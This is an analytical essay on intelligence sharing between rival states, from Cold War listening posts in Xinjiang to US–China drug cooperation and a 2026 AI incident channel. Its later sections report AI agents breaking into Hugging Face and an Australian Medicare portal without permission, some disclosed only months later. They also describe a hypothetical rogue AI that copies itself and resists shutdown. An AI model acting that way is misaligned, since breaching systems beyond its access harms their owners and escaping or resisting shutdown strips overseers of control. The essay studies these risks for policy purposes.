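The heads of the two foreign intelligence services have stayed in touch despite the war in Ukraine. In March 2025 CIA director John Ratcliffe spoke by telephone with his Russian counterpart, Sergei Naryshkin, and the Russian side said they had agreed to keep in regular contact. On 25 August 2026 Ratcliffe made an unannounced visit to Moscow. Two days later Naryshkin confirmed that they had met and said there was "nothing special about it" (The Moscow Times, *Russian Spy Chief Says Meeting With CIA Director Was ‘Nothing Special’*, 2026).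 He said only that they had discussed matters within the services' purview (Meduza, *Head of Russian intelligence service on meeting with CIA director*, 2026). A month later he described his contacts with the CIA's leadership as good (Sputnik, *Russian Foreign Intel Head Calls His Contacts With CIA Leadership Good*, 2026).

These accounts come from Naryshkin, who has an interest in showing that Russia is not isolated. The two spy chiefs could have talked for hours without sharing any intelligence, and they may have discussed Ukraine or prisoners instead of terrorism. Kolbe predicted in 2021 that, without another attack on the scale of 11 September, the two countries would only occasionally exchange threat information. The American warning about the Tsaritsyno museum, nine weeks after Ratcliffe's visit, was an exchange of this kind.

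## The United States and China: terrorism, cybercrime and fentanyl

The closest intelligence sharing between the United States and China began around 1980 and targeted the Soviet Union. Since the attacks of 11 September 2001, the two countries have mostly exchanged information about terrorists, hackers and drug traffickers. They have stopped and restarted these exchanges several times, usually stopping because of a dispute about something else.

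### The listening stations in Xinjiang

In early 1979, the CIA lost two stations in northern Iran to the Iranian revolution. The stations picked up the signals that Soviet missiles sent back during test flights, which helped analysts work out a missile's range and how many warheads it carried. The United States also needed these signals to check whether Moscow was complying with the arms-control treaty the two countries signed that June.

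Xinjiang, in western China, was another good place to monitor the two main Soviet test bases. A 1981 *New York Times* report, reposted in Alternate Timelines' *Sino-American SIGINT posts in China during the Cold War*, puts them 300 and 500 miles from the Chinese border. In April 1979 Joe Biden, then a senator, asked China's leader, Deng Xiaoping, whether he would accept American monitoring equipment. According to Spyscape's *Project Chestnut*, Deng said that if the Americans supplied the equipment and trained Chinese staff, China would operate it and share the data.

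The journalist Jane Perlez has confirmed some of what followed, although the CIA and the State Department have not answered her requests for records. NPR Illinois (2022) reports that American C-141 transport planes landed in Beijing full of equipment, and that about two dozen NSA technicians trained the Chinese to use it. China provided the sites, the operators and the secrecy. According to ThePrint, the sites were Qitai and Korla, and American technicians usually travelled there in pairs because the CIA worried about the mental health of anyone it sent alone. By mid-1981, according to Time, Americans went only occasionally, to check the equipment and presumably to pick up data.

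This was much closer to pooled collection than anything the Western Allies did with the Soviet Union during the Second World War, but it covered only one subject. Chinese personnel ran the equipment and could have withheld recordings, but China had little reason to, because it also feared Soviet missiles and wanted the same information about them. China also got to keep advanced American equipment, which the United States would probably not have handed over if it had expected to fight China soon.

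The secret came out in June 1981, while US secretary of state Alexander Haig was in Beijing. U.S. News & World Report (1981) described two stations, whereas the *Times* reported only one. Neither the leak nor a serious quarrel over American arms sales to Taiwan, which lasted until August 1982, seems to have ended the arrangement.

The end of the exchange is poorly documented, and neither government has published a date. Some accounts say it continued after the killings around Tiananmen Square in June 1989, when the United States banned arms sales to China, and faded as the Soviet Union collapsed. The best public confirmation that the stations existed comes from James Lilley, a former US ambassador to China. Gutman cites Lilley's acknowledgement in *CHESTNUT Program in PRC*, a request for CIA records.

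### Terrorism and the Uyghurs

The Uyghurs are a mostly Muslim people in Xinjiang, which many of them call East Turkestan. After the 11 September attacks, China asked the United States to treat violent Uyghur separatists as part of the same enemy as al-Qaeda. The State Department's counterterrorism coordinator, Francis Taylor, declined in December 2001.

Nine months later the United States changed its position. On 26 August 2002 Richard Armitage, the deputy secretary of state, announced in Beijing that the United States had listed the East Turkestan Islamic Movement (ETIM), a small group of Uyghur militants in Afghanistan, as a terrorist organization. The United Nations also listed the group on 11 September. In October the US attorney general, John Ashcroft, opened an FBI office at the embassy in Beijing, which China had approved earlier that year.

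Many observers suspected a trade. The United States wanted China not to obstruct it over Iraq in the UN Security Council, and China had issued new controls on missile exports just before Armitage's announcement. American officials said they had evidence against ETIM, including a plan to attack the US embassy in Kyrgyzstan. But they also blamed it for more than 200 attacks and 162 deaths. The Chinese government had published those figures that January for all the East Turkestan groups together, so the Americans had repeated a rival's figures and made them less accurate by attributing them all to one group.

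Access to prisoners was the most sensitive thing the United States shared with China. In September 2002 it let Chinese officials question the 22 Uyghurs it held at Guantánamo Bay, most of whom had been living in Afghanistan before the American invasion. It later concluded that most were not a threat, but refused to send any to China because they risked being tortured there. China demanded their return for years. The last three left Guantánamo for Slovakia at the end of 2013.

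From 2017 China detained a million or more Uyghurs and other Muslims in camps and described this as counterterrorism. Any name the FBI passed to Beijing could then help put an innocent person's relatives in a camp. In October 2020 Secretary of State Mike Pompeo removed the East Turkestan Islamic Movement (ETIM) from the Terrorist Exclusion List, which the United States uses in immigration cases. The State Department said there had been no credible evidence for over a decade that the group still existed.

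That is hard to reconcile with an American announcement in February 2018 that US aircraft had bombed training sites in Afghanistan used by ETIM. Part of the confusion is over names, since Uyghur militants in Afghanistan and Syria called themselves the Turkistan Islamic Party, which the UN treats as the same organization. The evidence may have justified both the listing and the delisting. But the United States listed the group when it needed China's help and delisted it when relations were at their worst in decades, so Chinese officials had reason to think both decisions were political.

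### The 2015 agreement on commercial hacking

In September 2015, Presidents Obama and Xi agreed that neither government would carry out or knowingly support the hacking of trade secrets to give its companies a competitive advantage. Obama's officials had let it be known that they were preparing sanctions on Chinese companies. China sent its top security official to Washington shortly before the summit and, according to *The Washington Post*, arrested several hackers whom the Americans had identified.

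The agreement did not cover ordinary espionage, so China could still steal the plans of a fighter aircraft for its air force, and the United States could still read Chinese officials' email.

The two governments also promised to respond promptly when asked for information about malicious activity coming from their territory. A request might include the internet address of a server in Shanghai and a log of what someone had done from it. Ministers would meet twice a year to review how quickly and how well each side had responded, and would have a hotline for requests that stalled. They met once in 2015 and twice in 2016, and agreed on guidelines for making requests. The Trump administration replaced these meetings with a broader law enforcement dialogue, which took place in October 2017 and then lapsed. Neither government has said how often anyone used the hotline.

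The best-known measurement of Chinese hacking in those years comes from *Redline Drawn* (2016), a report by the American security company FireEye. The report covered 72 groups that FireEye believed were based in China or otherwise served Chinese interests, and identified 262 intrusions by them into organizations' networks between early 2013 and mid-2016. The number of these intrusions active each month fell from about 60 in February 2013 to fewer than 10 in May 2016.

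There are several explanations for the fall:

- The agreement, or the threat of sanctions behind it, may have worked. But FireEye's numbers began to drop in mid-2014, over a year before the summit.
- The United States had indicted five Chinese military officers for hacking in May 2014, which fits the timing better.
- Xi was reorganizing the armed forces and fighting corruption, and may have stopped military hackers from working for companies on the side.
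- The hackers may have become harder to detect. FireEye could count only intrusions that it found, mostly on networks where it had customers or sensors.

The last explanation looked stronger in December 2018, when the United States charged two men it linked to China's Ministry of State Security. According to the indictment, their group broke into companies that manage other firms' computer systems and used that access to reach clients in at least a dozen countries. The campaign began around 2014, so some of the best Chinese hackers were apparently getting busier while FireEye's count was falling.

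Chinese hacking probably still declined, because clumsy military groups that had been easy to see mostly went quiet, but it never stopped. CrowdStrike, another security company, reported attempts on seven American technology and drug companies within weeks of the summit, the first a day after it. By November 2018 a senior NSA official, Rob Joyce, was saying publicly that China was breaking the agreement. The trade war had begun that summer, so China had less to lose by breaking it. But some of the hacking had begun in 2014, so the trade war can't explain all of it.

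Cooperation against ordinary online crime has been easier lately. The FBI and China's Ministry of Public Security have a working group on internet fraud, and in 2026 they carried out an operation against fraudsters with a third country's police, according to Yuyuan Tantian's *禁毒合作写入成果共识，中美还可以做更多事* (2026), a commentary from an outlet linked to Chinese state television. Neither government has to admit anything about its own hackers to arrest fraudsters.

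### Fentanyl, from 2019 to the tariff bargain

Fentanyl is a synthetic opioid so strong that a few milligrams can kill. In 2016 and 2017, 97% of the high-purity fentanyl that American officials seized from incoming shipments came from China, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Illicit Fentanyl and China's Role* (2026). Chemists could alter the molecule slightly to make a drug that no law yet covered. On 1 May 2019, at President Trump's request, China placed the whole class of fentanyl-type drugs under legal control, defining the class by chemical structure.

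Direct shipments of fentanyl from China almost ceased. Mexican cartels took over production, buying the ingredients, known as precursors, largely from Chinese companies. Many precursors have legitimate uses, which makes them harder to ban than the finished drug.

China used to arrest drug traffickers on American tips, but Brookings' *China and synthetic drugs* says it stopped acting on them, and on American indictments, from 2018. In May 2020 the United States restricted exports to a Chinese police forensic institute because of abuses in Xinjiang, and China complained that this harmed drug control. China formally suspended drug cooperation in August 2022, within days of a visit to Taiwan by Nancy Pelosi, the Speaker of the House, along with talks on climate, illegal migration and other crime.

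| | The wider relationship | Cooperation on drugs |
|---|---|---|
| May 2019 | Trump and Xi are negotiating over trade | China controls fentanyl as a class |
| 2020 | They quarrel over human rights | China begins to stall |
| August 2022 | Pelosi visits Taiwan | China suspends cooperation |
| November 2023 | Biden and Xi meet in California, and the United States lifts its restrictions on the forensic institute | Cooperation resumes |
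| November 2025 | The United States halves its fentanyl tariff after Trump and Xi meet in South Korea | China restricts exports of 13 chemicals to North America |
| May 2026 | Trump visits Beijing | China adds three chemicals |
| September 2026 | Xi visits Washington | China adds two more |

A new U.S.-China counternarcotics working group first met in Beijing in January 2024. The agenda for its August meeting included coordinating law enforcement and exchanging information on emerging threats, according to the White House's *Readout of the U.S.-PRC Bilateral Counternarcotics Working Group Senior Official Meeting* (2024). China says the two sides exchanged information more than a hundred times between the start of 2024 and March 2025. In her testimony to Congress, *China's Role in America's Fentanyl Crisis*, Liu (2026) points out that American accounts of the meetings give too little detail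 to check this claim.

After returning to office in 2025, Trump put an additional 10% tariff on Chinese goods because of fentanyl, then raised it to 20%. He cut it back to 10% after meeting Xi in October, and American officials were to monitor China's compliance, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Trump signs order to lower fentanyl-related tariffs targeting China* (2025). The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025) shows that their deal also covered rare earths, semiconductor companies and access to the Chinese market.

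The US Supreme Court struck down the tariff in February 2026, but China kept its side of the bargain. It now requires permits to export 18 chemicals to the United States, Mexico and Canada, according to the Associated Press' *China tightens controls on fentanyl-making chemicals shipped to the U.S* (2026). Beijing may have expected Trump to find another legal basis for the tariff, or it may have wanted something else from him. The dates of the new controls suggest that Chinese officials delayed them until summits.

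### What the two police forces tell each other

Most of the information the two countries share is about particular suspects. In one recent case, two Americans allegedly bought chemicals from China, soaked sheets of paper in synthetic drugs and had them delivered to prisoners. U.S. authorities gave China information on two Chinese suspects in early May 2026, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. make fresh headway in counternarcotics cooperation* (2026). Chinese police found that it matched an investigation of their own, combined the two and arrested 21 people in Hebei and elsewhere in mid-August.

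The two governments describe the seizure differently. *Chinese Nationals Arrested in China* (2026), a press release from the US Drug Enforcement Administration, reports 475 kilograms of synthetic cannabinoids and four illegal manufacturing sites. The Chinese ministry mentioned only precursors that the law does not yet restrict. Police may have seized both, and each government may have chosen to mention what suited it. The Americans could announce a large drug seizure, while China could show that it acts even against chemicals it has not yet restricted.

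China also shares information with the United States. Chinese police gave the FBI intelligence for the indictment in Ohio of two Chinese companies and six Chinese nationals, according to Fox News' *Patel says China to tighten controls on fentanyl chemicals*. The two countries' officials discuss trends, pill presses and money laundering as well. The Chinese delegation to a three-day meeting in Colorado in February 2026 included customs officers, prosecutors and central bankers, according to the DEA's *U.S. Drug Enforcement Administration and the People's Republic of China Hold Bilateral* (2026).

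This information is less secret than the work of the Xinjiang stations, but a tip about a chemical salesman can still expose an undercover buyer. DEA's *Chinese National Arrested in China* (2026) describes an American case against Wei Gong of Tianjin that rests partly on sales to an undercover agent. Chinese police used American information to arrest Gong in February 2026. China does not extradite its own citizens, so he will probably be tried there, and American prosecutors will have little say in the outcome.

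### Did prosecutions or precursor flows change?

Known prosecutions have increased since 2023. In 2024, China told the US Justice Department that it had arrested people at Hubei Aoks, a chemical company indicted in California, and had dissolved the firm. Yuyuan Tantian counts three joint drug investigations made public in 2026. This is clearly better than when China ignored American tips, but the number is small for a country with an enormous chemical industry. The State Department's 2025 report called Chinese enforcement "uneven and opaque".

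Several of the celebrated cases were about drugs other than fentanyl. The prison case involved mostly synthetic cannabinoids, Gong sold stimulants, and the defendants in DEA's *Chinese National and Las Vegas Man Charged* (2026) allegedly dealt in protonitazene, a different opioid. Police have to pursue the cases they can build, but the number of joint cases is a poor measure of the supply of fentanyl.

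Nobody can measure the flow of precursors directly, but deaths give an indirect indication. The Congressional Research Service puts American deaths from synthetic opioids at about 37,400 in 2025, 52% below the peak of 77,695 in the year to June 2023.

In *Did the illicit fentanyl trade experience a supply shock?*, Vangelov, Humphreys and colleagues (2026) argue that a disruption in the trade explains much of the fall in overdose deaths up to the end of 2024. They combined government data from the United States and Canada with discussions on Reddit, where users complained of a drought. According to PsyPost's *Sudden drop in fentanyl overdose deaths linked to Biden-era global supply shock*, most American fentanyl arrives finished from Mexico, whereas Canadian traffickers largely import precursors and make the drug themselves. If supply fell in both countries at once, the cause was more likely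 in China, where producers for both markets get their precursors, than in Mexico.

They say only that the disruption was "possibly tied to Chinese government actions", and Liu thinks even this claim should be treated with caution. Both countries also handed out more naloxone, which reverses overdoses, and treated more people for addiction.

Overdose deaths began to fall in mid-2023, several months before Biden and Xi agreed at their summit to resume cooperation. China may have tightened control over its chemical companies before the summit, for its own reasons or to prepare for it. The working group for exchanging intelligence first met in January 2024, so it cannot have started the decline, but it may have helped to prolong it. The DEA says some Chinese companies now seem reluctant to supply controlled precursors, and that many Mexican producers may be struggling to get them.

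Producers can also switch to other chemicals. Vanda Felbab-Brown of Brookings, in *What Washington Can Do to Address Fentanyl Flows from China* (Felbab-Brown, Caulkins and colleagues, 2025), criticizes the 2025 bargain for ignoring precursors that are not on any list. Some are industrial chemicals too common for governments to reasonably restrict. She also notes that China lacks American-style conspiracy and racketeering laws, which makes it harder to convict a supplier who sells a legal chemical to a criminal. The Hebei arrests suggest that Chinese police can sometimes get around this, but a single case can't show that they usually will.

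### Why cooperation stops when both sides would gain from it

Political scientists use the term "linkage" for a government making its behaviour on one issue depend on what happens on another. In Brookings' *The fentanyl pipeline and China's role in the US opioid crisis*, Felbab-Brown says that China extends police cooperation to countries it has, or wants, good relations with and denies it to others. In her view, the 2022 suspension followed China's "standard script".

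Fentanyl gives China leverage because few Chinese people use the drug, so suspending cooperation hurts the United States much more than China. China still loses something, since it wants American help in finding fugitives and its own citizens are victims of online fraud. The FBI has to be careful about helping with fugitives, because China has used Interpol to pursue dissidents. But China can bear these losses for longer than an American president can ignore tens of thousands of deaths a year.

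Linking cooperation to other disputes does damage even while cooperation is going well, because police know that it may stop. If there is a 25% chance each year that a quarrel will halt it, a three-month case like the one in Hebei has a 93% chance of finishing first, but a three-year case has only a 42% chance. Some cases do take that long. A tip the DEA gave China in 2023 led to two convictions in August 2026. An investigator who expects an interruption has good reason to prefer quick arrests to a search for the people behind the crimes, and will hesitate to reveal a source who may still be in place when relations worsen.

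The United States shares the blame. It sanctioned a Chinese police laboratory over Xinjiang while asking the same police for help with drugs, and it cited fentanyl as a reason for tariffs on unrelated goods. There were good reasons for the sanctions, but Chinese officials could fairly say that Washington had also tied drug cooperation to other disputes.

The United States may have to link drug control to other issues to get any cooperation from China. If China gains little from controlling precursors, only a complex barter in Sims's sense will work, with lower tariffs or a successful summit offered in return. Liu thinks Trump's pressure may have sped up Chinese controls, while Biden's working group was better suited to sustained contact, and wants to combine the two approaches. But when cooperation depends on trade concessions, trade disputes can disrupt it. Zha, in *Synthetic opioids management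 in Sino–American relations*, describes drug control as having risen from "low politics" between agencies to "high politics" between governments, which brings it more attention but leaves it less protected from other disputes.

For about a decade, neither country closed the Xinjiang stations to punish the other over Taiwan. Each wanted the recordings for itself, so a closure would have hurt both about equally. The public also knew little about the stations, so a leader would have gained less from closing them as a show of anger.

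In late 2026 relations are good enough for the police to keep working together. Trump said he had discussed fentanyl with Xi again in November, according to RIA Novosti's *Трамп заявил, что обсудил с Си Цзиньпином экономические отношения* (2026). But new American restrictions on AI chips and an unfinished tariff deal are already straining the truce, CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reports. If the truce breaks down, China will probably suspend the drug investigations again, because it has done so before and few other forms of cooperation would be easier for it to give up.

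## AI incidents and the US–China warning channel of 2026

In September 2026, after a summer of news about American AI systems breaking into other organizations' computers, the United States and China agreed to set up a dialogue on AI and an incident channel, a standing line for quickly telling each other about a serious accident or event. By early December, neither government had announced that the channel was working.

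### Rogue AI and loss of control

A rogue AI acts outside anyone's control. The term excludes misuse, such as a criminal using a chatbot to write a fraudulent email, because the software is still doing what a person told it to.

Loss of control means that the people responsible for a system can no longer correct or stop it, and it comes in degrees. If an AI agent (a system that carries out a task in many steps, for example by running programs and using websites) enters a computer it has no permission to use, its developer has lost control of it at least until someone notices and switches it off. In a much worse case, the system would copy itself to computers its developer could not reach and resist attempts to shut it down. No such case is publicly known.

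After a brief escape, a foreign government would want to know which computers the agent had entered and what it had taken or changed. If copies of the agent were still running, the government would urgently need to know where they were and how to stop them.

### Who learned of the 2026 break-ins, and when

In one of the 2026 incidents, OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a company whose website hosts AI models and data sets. Both companies are based in the US, but Chinese developers also publish models on Hugging Face, so the Chinese government would have had reason to ask what OpenAI's models had accessed or changed.

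In the second case, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, in June. The Australian government learned of it only in September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

Australia is in the Five Eyes, whose cyber security agencies issued their joint warning about frontier AI in the same month as the breach. But intelligence partners can share only what they know, and OpenAI, a private company, had the information first. If OpenAI had not told the US government either, the Australian government could not have learned of the breach any sooner through an arrangement with the US.

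There were similar delays in other cases. In *Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks*, an analysis for the Union of Concerned Scientists, Al-Sayed (2026) writes that some of the year's break-ins came to light only months later, and some only because companies reported themselves.

### From Beijing to New York

American and Chinese officials had met formally on AI only once before, in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons.

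Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026 and in Washington in September. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that the two summits together produced an agreement to improve communication on AI risks. Most of the details came in September.

On 20 September the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, met the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, in New York. Bessent told reporters afterwards that the United States had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security (Sedensky, 2026, *Bessent: US proposes AI incident alert system in talks with China*). The Chinese news agency Xinhua mentioned only issues "relating to AI". According to Sing Tao Daily's *中美將於深圳重啟AI安全對話 商討風險管控與應急機制* (2026), the Americans wanted an emergency line and a common view of the main risks, including AI agents that get out of control.

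*The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the negotiators kept American controls on chip exports out of the talks, and that Beijing did not immediately say whether it accepted the proposal. Leaving out the export controls probably helped, because neither government had to give way on their biggest dispute over AI to agree to a telephone line.

Trump seemed to rule out anything more ambitious. On the morning of 24 September he wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China did too, according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026). When the summit ended the next day, *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) noted that it had produced no formal AI agreement. That remained technically true late that night, when the White House announced both the dialogue and the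 channel in a fact sheet rather than a signed agreement.

### The White House and Chinese texts

China's State Council published its own version on 26 September. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the relevant lines of both:

| | White House | Chinese State Council |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
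| Subject | Risks and benefits related to SI | Risks and benefits related to AI |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Channel | For SI incidents | For AI incidents |

Trump prefers to call AI of any kind "super intelligence", a term researchers normally use for a system far more capable than any human. Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reports that the White House said both countries had agreed to use the new term. CNA's *China says it 'respects' Trump's 'super intelligence' switch from AI* (2026) reports that China's foreign ministry said it "attaches importance" to Trump's choice, but the Chinese text did not adopt the term.

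This is probably just a difference in vocabulary, but an official who wanted to avoid reporting something could argue that a clumsy agent in a health portal was not "super intelligence". A definition of "incident" would prevent that, but neither text has one. Both say that the two countries agreed to establish a channel, but neither gives a date for when it will exist.

### Did the November exchange take place?

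In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent said the coming Trump–Xi meeting in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue. According to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he expected the two countries to compare methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command. He also confirmed the plan for a direct channel and said the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems".

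Secretary of State Marco Rubio was more cautious that day, saying that there had been conversations at a technical level but "we don't have anything to announce" (IANS, *US-China AI talks still unfinished, says Rubio*, 2026).

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen for about an hour on 19 November and did discuss AI. Their governments described three results, none of them about the channel:

- Xi said the two countries should coordinate against AI security risks and make sure that AI always remains under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026).
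- Trump told NBC that both leaders thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails". He added that they had not gone into what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026).
- Bessent said the next day that they had agreed no major military operation should begin without a human being involved, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

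The third is the most specific, and it goes further than the 2024 understanding, which covered only nuclear weapons. However, it comes from an American television interview, and it concerns deliberate military uses of AI, so it would not have brought anyone news of the Medicare breach sooner.

Neither government seems to have announced a separate session of the dialogue. On 24 November the legal scholar Gilad Abiri wrote in the Chinese business publication Caixin that the next one was still due that month. Officials may have met quietly, or they may count the leaders' conversation as the promised exchange. Either way, the talks produced no published rules for the channel. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

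### What the two governments have not settled

Yuyuan Tantian, the outlet linked to Chinese state television, reported in October that negotiators had run short of time in September and had left the details for November. Its commentary *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* lists many of the open questions. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) adds two more, who would staff the channel and what would happen after an alert. Together they come to this:

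- Which risks count as major, and what behaviour by a model counts as a serious loss of control?
- Which incidents must a government report, how soon, and with what information?
- Who answers at each end, and may that person act without asking a superior?
- What must the recipient do after an alert, if anything?
- What happens to a government that stays silent?

Suppose the agent had broken into a health portal in Shanghai instead of the Australian one. American officials would first have to decide whether an incident with minor effects was worth reporting. If they reported it, Chinese engineers would want a technical record of the agent's actions so they could find any damage. The same record might reveal how an advanced American model works, or a weakness in the portal that other intruders could use before anyone repaired it.

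They would also have to admit that an American system had broken into a Chinese government computer. Such admissions would be routine for the channel, since Bessent has said that each side should be able to send prompt warnings about its own models. In most of the warnings described earlier, the sender reported somebody else's plot and could expect some gratitude. Here the United States would be more likely to receive a complaint, and Chinese officials might well suspect that American intelligence had sent the agent and was blaming a malfunction.

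### China's conditions

China has set some general terms. On 28 September, a reporter asked the foreign ministry whether the new dialogue, which he thought was closer to the American model, marked a change in China's position. The spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, replied that the United Nations should be the main channel for governing AI, according to Global Times' *China always participates in global AI governance with constructive, responsible attitude* (2026). In Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026), he describes the talks with Washington as part of a relationship based on "respect, fairness, and reciprocity". Yuyuan Tantian also wanted China to participate fully in the discussion and more countries to have a say.

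The United States and China can easily make an incident channel reciprocal by promising to report the same things. But many of the best-known incidents so far have involved American models, so under equal rules the United States might at first make most of the disclosures. A Chinese promise to report would also be hard to check, because if China reported nothing, the United States could not tell whether an incident had occurred.

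China also wants the United States to distinguish real security threats from commercial rivalry. It has complained for years that Washington stretches the definition of national security to hold back Chinese companies, especially through its controls on chips. If the channel followed this distinction, China would accept a warning about an escaped model but refuse to discuss, say, whether a Chinese company had copied an American model.

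American officials do not separate safety from competition. In the interview in which he praised the Shenzhen agreement, Bessent said American labs needed to stay ahead because that was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. Three days before the summit, his government had tightened its chip controls again. Some Chinese models may be dangerous, in which case the United States cannot leave them out of its warnings just because their makers are competitors. A workable rule would probably be based on what a system has done, such as entering a hospital's computers without permission, regardless of who might profit from the complaint.

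### Nuclear hotlines and notification centres

Al-Sayed describes a case in which AI agents break into a rival's critical infrastructure, or into military networks connected with nuclear weapons, and the rival mistakes this for the start of an attack. Cold War governments had similar fears about missile accidents and built three kinds of channel.

The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up the first hotline in June 1963. During the Cuban missile crisis the previous October, an important message from the Soviet leader had taken about half a day to reach the White House in readable form. The hotline was a pair of teleprinter circuits, not a red telephone, and each side wrote in its own language so translators could work carefully.

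The hotline between Washington and Moscow carried messages between leaders in a crisis. In June 1967, during the Six-Day War, Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the *Liberty*, by mistake. President Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow that American aircraft were flying towards the ship only to investigate. But the replies leaders received were not always honest. When President Carter used the hotline in 1979 to protest against the invasion of Afghanistan, Leonid Brezhnev replied that the Afghan government had asked for Soviet troops.

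The US–Soviet agreement of September 1971 on nuclear accidents comes closest to what an AI channel would need. Each country promised to notify the other immediately of an "accidental, unauthorized or any other unexplained incident" that might set off a nuclear weapon and risk war. The country that owned the weapon also had to try to make it harmless. A second clause covered unidentified objects detected by missile warning systems, and a third required advance notice of some missile tests.

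Each side decided for itself whether an event was dangerous enough to report, and a government embarrassed by its own mistake had good reason to decide it was not. In November 1979, a training program made American warning computers show a large Soviet missile attack. The news reached the press, and Brezhnev wrote to Carter to complain about the danger.

The agreement also covered only weapons. After a reactor at Chernobyl exploded in April 1986, the Soviet Union did not tell other countries for two days, by which time Swedish instruments had detected the fallout. Within five months, governments had negotiated a convention requiring early notification of nuclear accidents whose effects may cross borders. A civilian AI system that breaks into foreign computers is in some ways more like a leaking reactor than a stray missile. But a victim may never notice a skilful intrusion, whereas fallout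 sets off alarms in other countries.

Washington and Moscow agreed in 1987 to set up the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which were designed for routine use. Their staff have exchanged thousands of standard messages about missile tests, inspections and the movement of weapons. They work around the clock, so both sides know that the line works and that someone will read a message whenever it arrives. Al-Sayed thinks that agreeing on similar standard messages for AI could also push governments to sort out their own procedures.

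In 2013 the United States and Russia began using the centres for cyber incidents as well. On 31 October 2016 the Obama administration used the link to warn Moscow about interference in the American election. Russia confirmed the next day that it had received the message, but it answered only after the election, when it denied interfering. Routine messages also declined as relations worsened. After Russia suspended the New START treaty in 2023, the two countries stopped exchanging most of the treaty's notifications, though they continued to announce launches of long-range missiles under an older agreement.

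### Military lines that nobody answered

The United States and China have had a hotline between their leaders since 1998 and one between their defence ministries since 2008. The main problem with these hotlines has been that Chinese officials often do not answer.

In April 2001, before the military line existed, an American surveillance aircraft and a Chinese fighter collided near Hainan island. The Chinese pilot died, and the American crew made an emergency landing on Hainan. American diplomats tried for hours to reach someone in Beijing who would talk to them. On 4 February 2023, after an American fighter had shot down a Chinese balloon, China refused a call from the US secretary of defence, Lloyd Austin. China had also cut off several sets of military talks in August 2022, when it suspended cooperation on drugs because of a dispute over Taiwan, and it restored the talks only after the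 November 2023 summit.

One reason may be that Chinese officers cannot say much until the party leadership has decided on a position. Some Chinese officials also dislike crisis lines in principle. They think American aircraft might come closer to China if a collision were less likely to start a war, so they compare the lines to seat belts for people who drive too fast.

That objection is weaker for AI, since American companies would hardly release a more reckless model because Beijing had a hotline. But silence would be just as harmful. A channel for AI incidents would therefore need people on both sides who are authorized to receive a warning and ask questions about it immediately, and a promise to keep it open during other disputes. The 2015 cyber hotline had no such promise and lapsed when the meetings around it stopped. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026)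 reports that in September the two countries also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries, which suggests that both recognize the problem.

### A warning that starts with a company

Under the nuclear agreements, governments sent notifications about missiles they owned, but American frontier models belong to private companies. Washington only encourages these companies to share their models with the government before release, and it has little ability to detect an incident on its own. Al-Sayed concludes that a channel modelled on the nuclear centres would be pointless unless governments also regulated AI companies and held them accountable.

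A simple calculation supports much of this argument. Suppose a developer notices 80% of serious incidents within a day and promptly tells Washington about a quarter of those, and Washington passes on half of those reports. Beijing gets a prompt warning of 0.8 × 0.25 × 0.5, or 10%, of incidents. That figure would rise to 20% if Washington passed on everything, but to 40% if developers promptly reported everything they noticed and Washington still passed on only half. These numbers are illustrative, but the Medicare case suggests that the first report can be very late.

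The channel could still be useful. If China found an American AI agent in its computers, it could ask Washington about it before deciding how to respond. US officials might first learn of the incident from that question, and could then call the company and perhaps get the agent switched off the same day.

Abiri wants the two governments to discuss next what developers must do before they release a powerful AI system, because an alert only helps after something has gone wrong. Bessent's plan to exchange testing methods is a small step in that direction, but Trump said in Shenzhen that he would not allow strong regulation of AI.

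## Would a rogue AI make rivals share intelligence?

The United States and China agreed in 2026 to tell each other about AI incidents, but they have published no rules for doing so. Some writers in both countries think a rogue AI would give rivals a reason to share far more, because it would threaten them all.

### The case for cooperation

States usually withhold intelligence from a rival because the rival could use it against them. A rogue AI might weaken that reason. If a system escaped and copied itself to computers around the world, neither the United States nor China could shut down every copy on its own. Copies that China failed to find could attack American targets, so intelligence that helped China find them would also protect the United States.

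The Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) applies this argument to the Chinese Communist Party, whose core interest is staying in power. A rogue AI that caused chaos across China could threaten the party's rule. The center adds that the party probably worries more about American laboratories than Chinese ones, which it believes it has under control. Beijing would therefore want to know about American safeguards out of self-interest, even if neither government trusted the other.

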